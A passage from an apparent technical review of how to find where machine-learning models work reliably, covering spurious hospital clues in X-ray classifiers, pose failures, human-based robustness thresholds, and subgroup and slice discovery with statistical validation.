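|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
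| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the models did on X-rays from the training hospitals, but in Indiana all four unbalanced models scored below the balanced one. The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia. Two models, each trained on a single hospital system, also showed no significant drop in Indiana. The experiment is still strong evidence that the models used the hospital as a clue, because the researchers changed only how the cases were split between hospitals, and results at the training hospitals improved whichever hospital had more cases.

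Even a single hospital contained such clues. Another network identified whether X-rays came from Mount Sinai's emergency department or its inpatient wards, where pneumonia was more common, without an error in 6,254 images. The researchers could explain this only after looking through the images by hand and finding that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that the emergency department's images had inverted colours. A complete statement of the pneumonia model's domain would therefore need a condition such as "the link between scanner and illness is the same as in the training data". A radiologist would be unlikely to think of listing this condition, because the make of the scanner doesn't affect how radiologists look for pneumonia.

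Testing at more hospitals reveals such a clue only if the clue differs between them. Zech and colleagues mention pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat with a chest tube. A model could learn to detect the tube and do well wherever doctors use tubes, but miss patients who have just arrived in the emergency department and have no tube yet.

Those models date from 2018, so their error rates are not a precise guide to those of later models, but performance has continued to drop between datasets. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, studied a model that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays. It reached an AUC of 0.76 on patients from February 2020 to February 2021 and 0.67 on a second set from the same institution, which ran until January 2022. A domain statement that named only the institution would not have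 covered whatever changed between the two sets. The drop alone doesn't establish that the model relied on an irrelevant clue, since the disease and the patients may also have changed.

### Conditions that never varied

The hospital at least varied in Zech's data, so a researcher who recorded it could compare the results. That is impossible for a condition that was the same in every example. If all the training and test photographs show school buses standing on their wheels, the data support an estimate of

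P(f(X) ≠ Y | bus upright)

and no estimate at all of

P(f(X) ≠ Y | bus overturned).

Nothing in such a dataset indicates that "upright" is a condition of the model's success. It looks like part of what a bus is.

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, used computer graphics to supply the missing variation. They bought detailed three-dimensional models of 20 vehicles and 10 other street objects, such as traffic lights, and rendered pictures of them for Inception-v3, a Google image classifier. To check that the pictures were realistic enough, they first showed each object from 36 ordinary angles and distances. The classifier named 83% of these pictures correctly, compared with 77% of the real photographs in ImageNet, the standard collection its developers had trained it on.

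The researchers then chose the position, distance and rotation at random. For the median object, the classifier was right in only 3.09% of the pictures. Small turns were sometimes enough to cause an error, and in one case a tilt of about 8 degrees did so. Across the 30 objects, the classifier gave 990 of its 1,000 possible labels. Changing the lighting made little difference.

The 97% figure is easy to misread because the random poses gave every rotation the same weight, although vehicles spend nearly all their time on their wheels. The poses also included distant objects that took up little of the picture, and the classifier's correct answers came mostly from objects close to the camera, so some of the failures are due to the object's small size in the picture. But a side experiment shows that rotation clearly matters too. The classifier was far more accurate across all poses on ball-like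 objects, which look much the same from every angle.

The fault also seems to lie largely in the shared training data. Of the misclassified poses, AlexNet also got 99.9% wrong and ResNet-50 got 99.4% wrong. These two classifiers have different designs but were trained on the same photographs. YOLOv3, an object detector trained on a different collection, got 75.5% wrong. Adding images of the 30 objects in difficult poses to the training data did not help much with other objects of the same categories, such as a different school bus.

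A test that follows the operating profile would barely reveal that a classifier misreads overturned vehicles. If one in 10,000 vehicles on the road is overturned, misreading all of them raises the overall error rate by at most 0.01 percentage points. Yet a car approaching an accident needs to recognise what is lying in the road. Most drivers would say, if asked, that a bus on its side is still a bus, but developers whose data contains only upright buses have little reason to ask them.

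The three classifiers in this study date from 2012 to 2015, so applying the 97% to a current model would require a new test. The broader comparison of newer models below uses a measure that excludes rotation.

### Letting human judgement set the boundary

If people's expectations are hard to put into words, we can instead infer them from what people do. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) proposes that if a change to an image does not affect a person's decision, it should not affect the model's decision either. People then only have to recognise a car, without explaining what one is.

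To apply this rule, engineers need a scale for how much an image has changed. The settings of image-editing software will not do, because the same increase in brightness can reveal an object in a dark photograph and wash it out in a bright one. Hu and colleagues start from Visual Information Fidelity (VIF), a formula that compares an altered image with the original and estimates how much of the visible information survives. A VIF of 1 means that the quality matches the original, and 0 means that nothing useful is left. They define the visual change Δ as

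Δ = 1 − VIF,

and set it to 0 if the alteration is invisible, according to a second formula, or improves the image. Two altered versions of one photograph in their paper have values of 0.507 and 0.985.

About 2,000 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, took part in the experiments. Participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds, then a pattern of noise that cut off further visual processing, and then chose "car" or "not car". The short display was meant to make the comparison with a machine fair. The experiments used eight kinds of alteration, including frost, blur and noise, at strengths from slight to extreme, with 1,000 pairs of original and altered images for each kind. Five people judged each image, and nobody saw two versions of the same photograph. This produced 80,000 judgements on the larger of the study's two image collections, a part of ImageNet.

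The researchers then sorted the altered images by Δ and found the threshold t, the point at which human accuracy fell significantly below its level on the originals. They also found a second threshold, t′, at which people's answers on altered images began to differ significantly more often from their answers on the originals. These are some of the results for ImageNet.

| Alteration | Accuracy threshold t | Consistency threshold t′ |
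|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

By this measure, frost can remove more than four fifths of the visible information before people get noticeably worse at spotting a car at a glance. The thresholds apply only to images of the same kind. For CIFAR-10, which contains low-resolution images, the accuracy threshold for frost was 0.61. Within ImageNet, the thresholds were stable, and random subsets of 60% of the images gave statistically indistinguishable curves.

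### The two requirements

Write X for the original image, X′ for the altered one, and f and Y for the classifier and the correct label, as before. The first requirement, correctness-preservation, is

P(f(X′) = Y | Δ ≤ t) ≥ P(f(X) = Y).

The classifier's accuracy on altered images within the human range must be at least as high as on the originals. The second, prediction-preservation, is

P(f(X′) = f(X) | Δ ≤ t′) ≥ P(f(X′) = f(X) | Δ ≤ δ),

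where δ is a very small change. The classifier must keep its original answer as often across the whole human range as it does when the image has barely changed. Engineers can test this without correct labels, so they can use unlabelled photographs from the place where the system will work.

Both formulas test robustness and contain no tolerance, so passing them doesn't show that frost is inside the reliability domain. In a small example from Hu and colleagues, a classifier satisfies the first requirement although it recognises only one third of the original images and one third of those with changed brightness.

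The requirements also average performance over the whole range up to the threshold. A classifier could handle light frost well but fail near the threshold, and the average might not reveal the failure, as with night rain in the traffic-sign example. Engineers could avoid this by dividing the range into bands and testing each.

### What the tested models did

Hu and colleagues tested 13 image classifiers, and none satisfied the requirements with 95% confidence. The failures varied widely in size. On ImageNet, adding frost to the pictures lowered the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard classifier, from 99.57% to 99.07%. On CIFAR-10, changing the contrast lowered one model's accuracy from 99.36% to 91.33%. The accuracies are high because the models, like the people, only had to separate cars from everything else.

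The statistical test is stricter for models than for people. People count as unaffected unless the data show a significant drop, while a model counts as affected unless the data show with 95% confidence that there is no drop. A model whose accuracy did not change would pass this test only about one time in 20. ResNet-50, for example, failed the test for noise even though its estimated drop was 0.0045 with a standard deviation of 0.0061, which is well within the range of chance. The failure of all 13 models is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds, at least for the ImageNet models, though the drop of eight percentage points on CIFAR-10 is harder to dismiss.

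The second requirement revealed problems that accuracy alone would have missed. Under heavy image compression, one CIFAR-10 model lost less accuracy than five of the six other models but was the worst at giving the same answers as before compression. This can happen when a model gets some images right only before compression and others only after it.

*Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger comparison, in which 7,718 participants sorted images altered in 14 ways into 16 categories instead of two. It also drops the threshold and compares accuracy over the full range of Δ, from 0 to 1. The 21 models included CLIP, trained on images with captions, and DINOv2, trained on images without labels. No model matched human accuracy over the whole range, and the gap was largest for blur. Under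 very strong noise, with Δ above about 0.85, the best three models were more accurate than people.

The participants' accuracy fell in much the same way under four kinds of noise, while the models' accuracy depended on the kind. Under strong noise, the models did better when the random disturbances followed a uniform distribution than when they followed a bell curve. The experiment thus identified a condition that affects the models' accuracy but that people can hardly perceive.

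Shen and colleagues also showed that retraining can narrow the gap between model and human performance. They retrained a standard ResNet-50 on altered images made from about 12,000 photographs. Its average accuracy over the full range of frost rose from 43% to 58%, but it still performed well below humans.

### Extension to object detection

A detector has to place a box around each object as well as name it, so "the same decision" is harder to define. Hu, Marsso and colleagues (2023), in *DecompoVision*, split the task into finding the object and naming what is in the box. Precision, the share of a detector's reports that are right, then splits in the same way:

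precision of detection = precision of location × precision of naming, given the right location.

If 90% of the boxes are in the right place and 80% of those have the right name, the detector's precision is 72%. Box placement and naming each have their own requirement and human experiment, in which participants either draw boxes or name the object in an existing box. The researchers estimate that this split can save a third of the experiment time because the results can be reused for other tasks. According to the project's page *Human Experiment*, the trials covered artificial frost and changes in brightness.

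If neither factor falls when frost appears, their product cannot fall, so a detector that meets both partial requirements also meets the overall one. But a detector can meet the overall requirement while failing a partial one. If frost lowers the precision of location from 90% to 80% and the precision of naming rises from 80% to 90%, the product is still 72%, although the detector has become worse at locating objects.

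Scoring location and naming separately can help in choosing between models. In a test on photographs of people, two detectors had the same overall score, 0.39. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how well they met the requirements, the first scored 0.77 for location and 0.84 for naming, and the second scored 0.81 for location and 0.73 for naming. The second might be better for a car that must stop for anything in its path, since where the obstacle is matters more than what it is called.

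Human judgements of location are harder to turn into a number. Engineers usually score a predicted box by intersection over union (IoU), the area it shares with the correct box divided by the total area the two cover. Strafforello, Rajasekar and colleagues surveyed more than 70 people and found that they often preferred one error to another with the same IoU. An IoU threshold can therefore accept or reject both boxes when people would accept only one.

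### Where human judgement gives no answer

The thresholds describe what people expect of a model. Hu and colleagues could calculate the frost threshold of 0.84 before running any classifier, because it does not depend on how well a model performs. The method helps engineers write down an intended domain, but they still have to measure where their own model works.

Setting a threshold from human accuracy also requires a task that people can do. No pilot can tell a helicopter's weight from a few seconds of flight measurements, so there is no human accuracy on which to base the weight estimator's threshold. Shen and colleagues also found that some models can still extract information under heavy noise when people cannot. A human threshold would leave out this range of noise, even though the models could be useful there.

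The human-based rule can be wrong when people can't see the signal. For example, an early sign of disease might change an X-ray so slightly that no radiologist notices. A model that detects the sign should change its answer, but the rule would count that change as a fault. The rule works for photographs of cars because the right answer depends on what people can see in them.

The method does not cover rotation because VIF compares an image with its original region by region. This works for changes such as blur, noise and brightness, but if an object is turned over, the formula no longer gives a meaningful value, even though people can still easily recognize the object. The method therefore could not have set a threshold for Alcorn's overturned buses. Shen and colleagues name geometric changes as a limitation and call for other measures.

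A change of scanner is harder to handle. People read both kinds of X-ray equally well, so the intent of the rule is that the model should too. But someone first has to think of the scanner as a possible alteration and find a way to simulate it. Zech and colleagues discovered the difference between the X-rays only after their models had used it.

### Partial specifications and expert elicitation

Engineers who cannot completely define a concept can still write a partial specification, which states some conditions that any correct answer must meet. Prediction-preservation is an example, since it requires stable answers without defining a car. Engineers can write other conditions for rotation, such as "the label of a vehicle must not change when it turns over", and test them with the kind of graphics that Alcorn and colleagues used. Software testers call such rules metamorphic relations. Each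 rule relates the outputs for two related inputs, so a tester can check it without knowing the right output for either. Mattioli and colleagues list simpler properties that requirements can specify, such as the range an output must fall within.

A partial specification can expose a faulty model but cannot establish that a model is correct. For example, a program that labels every picture "bus" passes every test of stability because it never changes its answer. The rules in a partial specification also have exceptions. A mirrored photograph of a bus still shows a bus, but mirroring a left-turn sign turns it into a right-turn sign, so somebody who knows the subject has to decide where each rule applies.

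Expert elicitation, the systematic questioning of specialists about conditions that might matter, also starts from that person's knowledge. The scenarios for the drone detector came from such questioning. A checklist can make the questions less dependent on what happens to come to mind. Hu and colleagues chose their alterations with CV-HAZOP, a list of things that can go wrong in computer vision. Each entry combines a place in the process, such as the light source, the object or the camera, with a property and a way it can deviate. Defocus blur, for instance, corresponds to an entry about the camera's focus.

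The list has 1,470 entries, and Hu and colleagues kept the 954 that a change to a single image could represent. They left out entries about time, several cameras working together and the algorithm itself. Of 50 alterations available in standard software, 45 matched an entry, and 31 of those could vary continuously. After removing alterations that duplicated an entry, they tested eight. They therefore did not test most of the hazards the experts had identified, often because no standard software could produce them.

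Experts also have to convert words into limits. They may agree that heavy frost is dangerous but disagree about how much frost is heavy, and human experiments can help set the limit. A greater problem is that experts know what makes an image difficult for people or for cameras in general, but a particular model may depend on something else. Zech's team included radiologists but missed the inverted colours until they went through the images. To find such conditions, engineers have to start with the model's errors and look for what the misclassified inputs have in common.

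## How does testing reveal where a model works?

Evaluators find where a finished model works by running it on labelled examples and looking for conditions in which errors are unusually common or rare. They need to describe each set of conditions, for example as "rain at night", so that people can tell in advance whether a new input falls within it.

### Error rates for known groups

The simplest way is to choose the groups before the test and count the errors in each one. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru did this in *Gender Shades*, their 2018 audit of commercial face recognition software. They found that models from leading technology companies were significantly less accurate on the faces of women with darker skin. According to *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023), campaigners used this finding to bring about fundamental changes in how developers put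 together face datasets.

Evaluators who break down errors by one condition at a time can miss a group defined by two, such as women with darker skin. In the traffic-sign example, the overall error rate for rainy test images is 10.5%, which doesn't reflect the model's performance in either daytime rain (4%) or night rain (30%).

Medical models have shown similar gaps. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) cites 2022 work by Daneshjou and colleagues in which leading classifiers of skin lesions did noticeably worse on darker skin, which had few examples in the training data.

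A breakdown can also show that a model with a poor average works well on some inputs. In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) gave the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 160 questions that each asked for a renewal code in a document full of tables. Half of the questions took one lookup, from project to code. The other half took three, from project to vendor, vendor to subsidiary, and subsidiary to code. The model got 58 answers wrong, an error rate of 36%. The rate was only 7.5% on the questions with one lookup, but 65% on those with three, where the model sometimes stopped early and returned the vendor's or subsidiary's key. With a tolerance of 10%, the model would fail on the full set of questions but pass on those with one lookup.

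Repantis and colleagues knew where to look because they had built the long chains into the questions. Evaluators usually don't know where to look, and they can't check every combination of conditions by hand. If a group can require, exclude or ignore each of ten yes-or-no conditions, there are 3¹⁰ − 1 = 59,048 possible groups.

### Searching for regions

Subgroup discovery methods search such combinations automatically. *Identifying domains of applicability of machine learning models for materials science* (Sutton, Boley and colleagues, 2020) applies them to regression models that predict a property of crystals. The paper calls the result a "domain of applicability" and derives it from measured errors, whereas chemists usually start from closeness to the training data.

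The search works with selectors. A selector is a list of simple conditions joined by "and":

σ(x) = π₁(x) and π₂(x) and … and πₚ(x).

Each π is an inequality on one property, such as "the crystal's unit cell contains at least 50 atoms". The unit cell is the block of atoms that repeats throughout a crystal. People can read a selector, compare it with another model's, and use it to pick new materials inside the region.

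A selector marks out a box whose sides are parallel to the axes, which fits some boundaries poorly. For the aircraft that Stefani and colleagues studied, the height difference that still poses a danger shrinks as the encounter approaches, so the boundary slants and a box can only approximate it. Evaluators can partly solve this by adding calculated properties, such as the ratio of two lengths, to the list.

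The search then needs a score for comparing selectors. Sutton and colleagues use impact:

impact = coverage × (mean error over all cases − mean error in the region).

The formula includes coverage because a search for low error alone would tend to pick tiny regions that happen to contain a few easy cases. For a classifier, each case has an error of 0 or 1, so the mean error is the error rate.

Suppose a model's overall error rate is 0.10 and the search has found two regions.

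| Region | Coverage | Error rate | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 0.05 | 0.40 × (0.10 − 0.05) = 0.020 |
| B | 10% | 0.01 | 0.10 × (0.10 − 0.01) = 0.009 |

The search returns A. But if the use allows an error rate of at most 0.02, only B is reliable, and A exceeds the limit by a wide margin. Impact doesn't account for the error rate that the use allows, so the region with the highest impact may lie outside the reliability domain. Sutton and colleagues acknowledge in their paper's supplement that a positive impact guarantees only "increased" applicability, and that sometimes even the best region is barely better than the whole.

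The supplement also shows how to adjust the relative weight of coverage and the reduction in error, by raising the first to the power w and the second to the power 1 − w, with w between 0 and 1. Setting w to 0.5 leaves the ranking unchanged. In the example, B ranks above A when w is below about 0.3. Evaluators still have to check that the error in the top-ranked region is within their tolerance, since no value of w guarantees this.

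### How the search avoids trying everything

In the crystal study, there were 312 inequalities to choose from and about five million ways to pick three of them. The problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves it quickly in every case. Sutton and colleagues used branch-and-bound, which finds the best selector without examining every combination.

The algorithm starts with broad regions and narrows them by adding conditions. Adding a condition can only remove cases, so the best any narrowing could do is keep exactly the cases with below-average error. The algorithm computes the impact of this ideal selection, even if no selector produces it. If that impact is lower than the best found so far, the algorithm skips the region and everything inside it.

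For example, suppose the best impact so far is 0.020 and the overall mean error is 0.10. A new region contains 20 of 100 test cases, and ten of those have below-average errors, with a mean of 0.04. These ten cases are a 0.10 share of the test set, so no narrower version of the region can have an impact above 0.10 × (0.10 − 0.04) = 0.006, and the algorithm drops it. The algorithm also skips selectors that pick out the same cases as one it has already tried. On the 600 test materials in the study, the search took 11 seconds, while fitting one of the models took about 10 minutes.

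### The oxide study

Transparent conducting oxides let light through and conduct electricity, which makes them useful for touch screens and solar cells. Sutton and colleagues used a dataset of 3,000 oxides of aluminium, gallium and indium from a public competition. The models predicted each crystal's formation energy, a measure of its stability, so that researchers could find the most stable structure for a given composition.

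The three main models used the same learning method but differed in how they turned a crystal into numbers. MBTR records the elements present and the distances between pairs of atoms, SOAP describes the arrangement of neighbouring atoms around each atom, and n-gram counts chains of bonded atoms. The researchers trained each model on 2,400 oxides and tested it on the other 600.

The researchers treated errors above 24.9 meV per cation (thousandths of an electronvolt for each metal atom) as too large. This limit is half the average energy gap between the most stable structure and the runner-up, which is 49.8 meV per cation. If the predictions for two structures are each off by less than half the gap between them, the errors cannot reverse their order. Mean errors in the table are in the same unit.

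| Model | Mean error, all oxides | Mean error in region | Coverage of region | Errors too large, all oxides | Errors too large, in region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBTR | 14.2 | 7.6 | 44% | 12.8% | 1.7% |
| SOAP | 14.1 | 11.7 | 78% | 13.3% | 9.0% |
| n-gram | 14.7 | 10.2 | 52% | 16.2% | 10.8% |

The models look interchangeable when compared by their mean errors over all oxides. If at most, say, 5% of predictions may have errors that are too large, no model is reliable overall, and MBTR's region is the only reliable one in the table. Outside that region, about 21% of MBTR's predictions must have such errors, since its overall share is 12.8%.

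A fourth model, which used only averaged properties of the atoms, had no region where it was much more accurate than it was overall. Its mean error was 65.5 over all oxides and 60.2 in its best region.

The selectors also select different crystals. MBTR's region contains crystals with at least 50 atoms in the unit cell, an angle of at most 98.83° between the cell's two longest sides, and an average distance of at most 2.06 ångströms between aluminium and oxygen. SOAP's region depends only on the shape of the cell. The longest side is at most 3.87 times as long as the shortest, and two of the angles have limits.

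For SOAP, the researchers could test why the selector included a condition on the ratio of the unit cell's sides. The model considered only atoms within 10 ångströms of each other, but some unit cells are about 24 ångströms long. When the researchers raised the cut-off to 20 ångströms, the condition barely changed. At 30 ångströms, which is longer than any cell, a minimum length for the shortest side replaced it. The first selector had thus revealed a specific weakness in the model's design.

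The difference between the regions depends partly on the scoring. The search in the main study minimised the relative error, which is the deviation divided by the true value. When Sutton and colleagues repeated the search with the absolute error in the supplement, MBTR and SOAP had the same selector in most runs. SOAP's new region covered 65% of the oxides with a mean error of 8.6, down from 11.7. According to the supplement, SOAP also has a region that matches MBTR's original one in coverage and error, but the standard scoring ranked a larger region higher. The study therefore supports the claim that models with equal average errors can work in different regions, but the table exaggerates MBTR's lead over SOAP.

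### Finding a region and checking it

A search that compares thousands of regions will find some that look good by luck. Suppose a classifier has a true error rate of 10% everywhere, and an evaluator examines 100 separate regions with 50 test cases each. The chance of at most one error in a given region is

0.9⁵⁰ + 50 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴⁹ ≈ 3.4%.

About three of the 100 regions will therefore show an error rate of 2% or less, although the classifier is no better there than anywhere else. A region's error rate is biased downwards when measured on the same data used to find the region, just as a model's accuracy is biased upwards when measured on its training data. The remedy in both cases is to measure again on new data, which here means cases not used in the search.

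In *From Explainable to Reliable Artificial Intelligence*, Narteni, Ferretti and colleagues (2021) looked for "safety regions" in which a prediction of "no danger" is never wrong. They trained sets of simple rules to predict collisions in simulated convoys of automated vehicles and to detect fatigue in workers from motion sensors. The rules classified no dangerous cases as safe on the training data, but on test data they classified 4% to 11% of them as safe. Tightening the thresholds reduced these errors, but fewer harmless cases were then classified as safe. For one set of fatigue rules, the share of dangerous cases classified as safe fell from 6% to 2%, and the share of harmless cases classified as safe fell from 75% to 42%.

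Sutton and colleagues split their 600 test oxides into six groups of 100. In each of six runs, they used 500 oxides to search for a region and the remaining 100, the validation set, to measure the model's error in that region. They then adopted the selector that most runs had produced. The errors in the table above come from the validation sets.

The repeated runs also test whether the boundary is stable. The n-gram selector appeared in five of the six runs, and the SOAP and MBTR selectors in four each. One of MBTR's four had an angle limit of 93.8° instead of 98.8°, which the researchers considered negligible. Of MBTR's other two runs, one lacked the condition on the distance between aluminium and oxygen, and the other had conditions on the cell's shape instead of a minimum number of atoms. An evaluator who split the data only once could have published any of these versions as the model's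 domain.

The 1.7% figure has considerable statistical uncertainty because it corresponds to only about three oxides. At 44% coverage, each validation set contains about 44 oxides from MBTR's region, or about 176 across the four runs that found the selector. Search and validation also weren't fully separate, because choosing the most frequent selector used all six runs and therefore all 600 oxides. This seems to have done little harm, since the mean error in MBTR's region was 7.6 in both the search and validation data.

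Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues (2025), in *SubROC*, build a statistical test into the procedure for classifiers. They divide each dataset into four equal parts, for training the model, searching for subgroups, testing their significance, and evaluating the results. The search looks for weak and strong subgroups. In the paper's illustration, a diagnostic model does badly for women in rural areas and very well for male teenagers. (Whether its makers may then limit the model to male teenagers is a separate decision.)

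To test a subgroup, the program draws 1,000 random subsets of the same size, with the same ratio of sick to healthy people, and counts how many deviate from the overall performance at least as much as the subgroup does. The ratio has to match because it can affect the score by itself. The program then corrects for the number of subgroups tested. It can also mark down a subgroup whose score hardly exceeds that of a broader one, which keeps the list from filling up with variants of the broader subgroup, such as "women in rural areas who own a car".

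### Images and text without recorded conditions

The oxide search relied on a table of properties for every crystal, but photographs and texts rarely come with one. Slice discovery means looking for subgroups ("slices") of errors in such data without knowing the conditions beforehand.

Most methods begin with an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes for each input so that similar inputs get similar lists. A clustering program then groups inputs that have similar embeddings and similar errors, and a person or a second program names each group, for example "stop signs in snow". Domino (2022) uses embeddings from CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. Because CLIP places images and phrases in the same space, Domino can name a group of images by finding the phrases closest to it.

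When a method groups similar embeddings first and names the groups later, the members of a group may have nothing in common that people can put into words. *HiBug2* (2025) cites three studies that found such methods often fail to form coherent groups. It instead starts by generating a list of visual attributes that suit the task, then searches combinations of them for high error, much as subgroup discovery does.

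CB-SLICE, a method by Konforti and colleagues, works with classifiers that first predict a set of concepts ("medium size", "lake in the background") and then derive their answer only from these. It changes one predicted concept at a time and measures how much the answer changes. It keeps the concepts with the largest effect, sorts the misclassified images into groups by their predicted concepts, and names each group after the concepts that most determine which images belong to it. The names therefore refer to concepts the classifier uses. Domino takes its names from CLIP, so they reflect what CLIP has learned about the images, which may be unrelated to why the classifier got them wrong.

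Object detectors add another difficulty because one photograph can contain many objects. If a detector finds nine pedestrians and misses one behind a parked van, the error applies to that pedestrian, not to the whole image. Zhang et al. (2025), in *GH-ESD*, criticise earlier methods for still calculating errors image by image.

### Tests with planted weaknesses

To test these methods, researchers create classifiers with known weaknesses and check whether a method finds them. One public collection, dcbench, offers 886 such cases, according to *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025). Each consists of a trained image classifier and a dataset with the weak groups already marked. Some groups are exceptions to a misleading pattern in the data, others are rare, and others have unreliable labels.

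Konforti and colleagues compared CB-SLICE with four earlier methods and a simple clustering baseline on four tasks. In one, the classifier separates landbirds from waterbirds, and its training photographs mostly show landbirds on land and waterbirds on water. The planted weaknesses are the exceptions, such as landbirds on water. In the other three tasks, the exceptions are men with blonde hair, cats outdoors, and sums of handwritten digits that rarely occur in a certain colour.

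For each planted group, they found the best-matching discovered group and counted how many of that group's ten most typical images belonged to the planted group. They then repeated the count for all the images in the discovered group. The table gives the results for Domino and CB-SLICE on the same classifiers.

| Task | Domino, ten most typical | Domino, all images | CB-SLICE, ten most typical | CB-SLICE, all images |
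|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 62% | 24% | 83% | 76% |
| Faces | 64% | 53% | 84% | 66% |
| Cats and dogs | 86% | 40% | 91% | 86% |
| Sums of digits | 41% | 2% | 100% | 95% |

For cats and dogs, 86% of Domino's ten most typical images belonged to the planted group, but only 40% of all the images did. Someone who inspects only the top ten, as people usually do, would greatly overestimate the planted group's share.

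For the birds, CB-SLICE's list of concepts already included the background, the condition it had to discover. In practice, an evaluator's list may not include the relevant condition. CB-SLICE also sorts only misclassified images, while several of the other methods must first separate errors from correct answers. Konforti and colleagues concede that the method may do worse if the concepts are incomplete or wrongly annotated. For groups that matched none of the planted weaknesses, they could only judge from examples whether the explanation was plausible.

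The name given to a group can be wrong even when the group is useful. For one group of misclassified women in the face task, Domino's keywords included "man", and another method, Bias-to-Text, produced "native". Developers who acted on either word would collect the wrong photographs.

### Whether people draw the right conclusion

A group of errors with an accurate name can still mislead. In the traffic-sign example, 28% of all the misread signs in the test set come from clear days, simply because most of the photographs do. A program could gather these errors into a neat group and label it "clear weather", yet the classifier gets only 1% of clear-day signs wrong. The share of errors that occur in a condition,

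P(X in C | f(X) ≠ Y),

is different from the error rate in that condition,

P(f(X) ≠ Y | X in C),

and only the second determines whether C belongs to the reliability domain. To measure it, evaluators have to collect new examples of the condition, including those that the model gets right. Even planted weaknesses can be milder than their names suggest. The bird classifier got about 80% of landbirds on water right.

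Johnson and colleagues tested whether people avoid this mistake. They trained a standard image classifier to recognise objects in everyday photographs, without deliberately giving it any weaknesses. Two methods, Domino and PlaneSpot, each produced 20 groups of images, and another 20 groups contained randomly chosen images that the model got wrong. The objects were aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. Fifteen computer science students with some experience in machine learning each looked at 12 groups, without knowing where they came from, and described the kind of image they thought the model had trouble with.

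The researchers then searched for new images that matched each description and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower on these images than on images of the object in general. They found enough images to check 136 of the 180 descriptions.

| Source of the group | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
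| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Random errors | 35% |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. On its own, the 35% shows how often people found a real weakness just by looking through unsorted mistakes.

The students found the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot easier to describe than groups of random errors, and their descriptions fitted about 13 of the 20 images shown, compared with 9 for random errors. But a good fit did not make a description more likely to be correct. Among descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions of groups from the two methods. Johnson and colleagues suspect that the methods cause this, because they pick the images with the most errors. A group can then consist entirely of, say, snowy photographs that the model got wrong, even though the model handles most snowy photographs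 well.

The students also disagreed about what they saw. The three who looked at the same group gave equivalent descriptions in only a quarter of cases, such as one where all three wrote that the model had trouble with broccoli on pizza. In 30% of cases, they gave three different descriptions.

The study was small, its participants were students, and its limit of 20 percentage points was strict. More descriptions would have counted as correct under a lower limit, although Domino stayed ahead at every limit the researchers tried. The main lesson, that a named slice is a hypothesis and evaluators need fresh data to confirm it, doesn't depend on the exact percentages.

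### A stricter check on text

Repantis and colleagues apply that principle to language models with a procedure called JANUS. It starts from a fixed list of yes-or-no properties, such as "the question is long", and splits the test questions in two. For each property, it calculates the difference in error rate between questions with and without that property in one half. It then shuffles the yes and no labels at random to create decoys with no real connection to the errors, and calculates the same difference for them.

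The decoys show how large a difference chance can produce. If L is the number of real properties and K the number of decoys, the program estimates the share of false findings above a threshold as

(L / K) × (decoys above the threshold) ÷ (real properties above the threshold).

For example, if there are 10 properties and 200 decoys, and 6 properties and 4 decoys exceed a threshold, the estimate for that threshold is (10/200) × 4 ÷ 6, or about 3%. The program chooses the lowest threshold that keeps the estimate at 10% or less. A property that passes must then show a difference of at least 10 percentage points in the same direction on the other half of the questions.

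Six properties passed in the audit with renewal codes. Five involved the long chains. The sixth was that the model made fewer errors when the relevant rows came late in the tables, which the researchers regard as peculiar to this experiment. They then tried samples from two public benchmarks, with no planted weaknesses. The model got 66 of 150 questions wrong on MuSiQue and 59 of 115 on LongBench v2. SliceLine, an existing search method, found groups with high error rates in both samples, but neither JANUS nor several standard statistical tests confirmed any of them.

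This doesn't mean that the errors were random, because a test with only a hundred or so questions can miss even large differences. The researchers simulated tests of the same size with one real difference of 15 percentage points, and JANUS detected it in less than 10% of the simulations. It detected the difference about 80% of the time only when the difference reached roughly 36 points with the MuSiQue sample and 46 with LongBench v2. For comparison, the gap between clear days and night rain in the traffic-sign example is 29 points.

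JANUS was also less strict than a standard correction for multiple tests in trials with the LongBench v2 setup. When the researchers shuffled the errors so that every finding had to be false, JANUS still confirmed at least one in 8.5% of trials, compared with 1.4% for the standard correction. Using 1,000 decoys instead of 100 lowered its rate to 3.7%. On these data, decoys had no advantage over the standard tests, so the second half of the data is more important to the procedure than the decoys.

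### What a map leaves out

Every method here depends on some description of the inputs. Subgroup discovery combines recorded properties, so it cannot return a condition that uses an unrecorded one. If Zech and colleagues had searched their X-rays by age, sex and diagnosis, no selector could have included the make of the scanner. At best, the search would have found a proxy for it, such as a type of patient that mostly went to one department.

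Slice discovery only partly removes this restriction. An embedding may capture the inverted colours that distinguished the two departments' X-rays even though no one recorded them. But if the embedding misses a feature, errors that depend on that feature will be scattered across many groups, and a person inspecting the groups may see no pattern.

A condition must also vary in the test data for testing to reveal its effect. Repantis and colleagues wanted to know whether MuSiQue questions are harder when the relevant paragraphs are not next to each other, but the paragraphs were separated in 141 of the 150 questions, and the remaining nine were too few for a comparison. All 115 questions from LongBench v2 were labeled "short", so the results provide no information about long documents.

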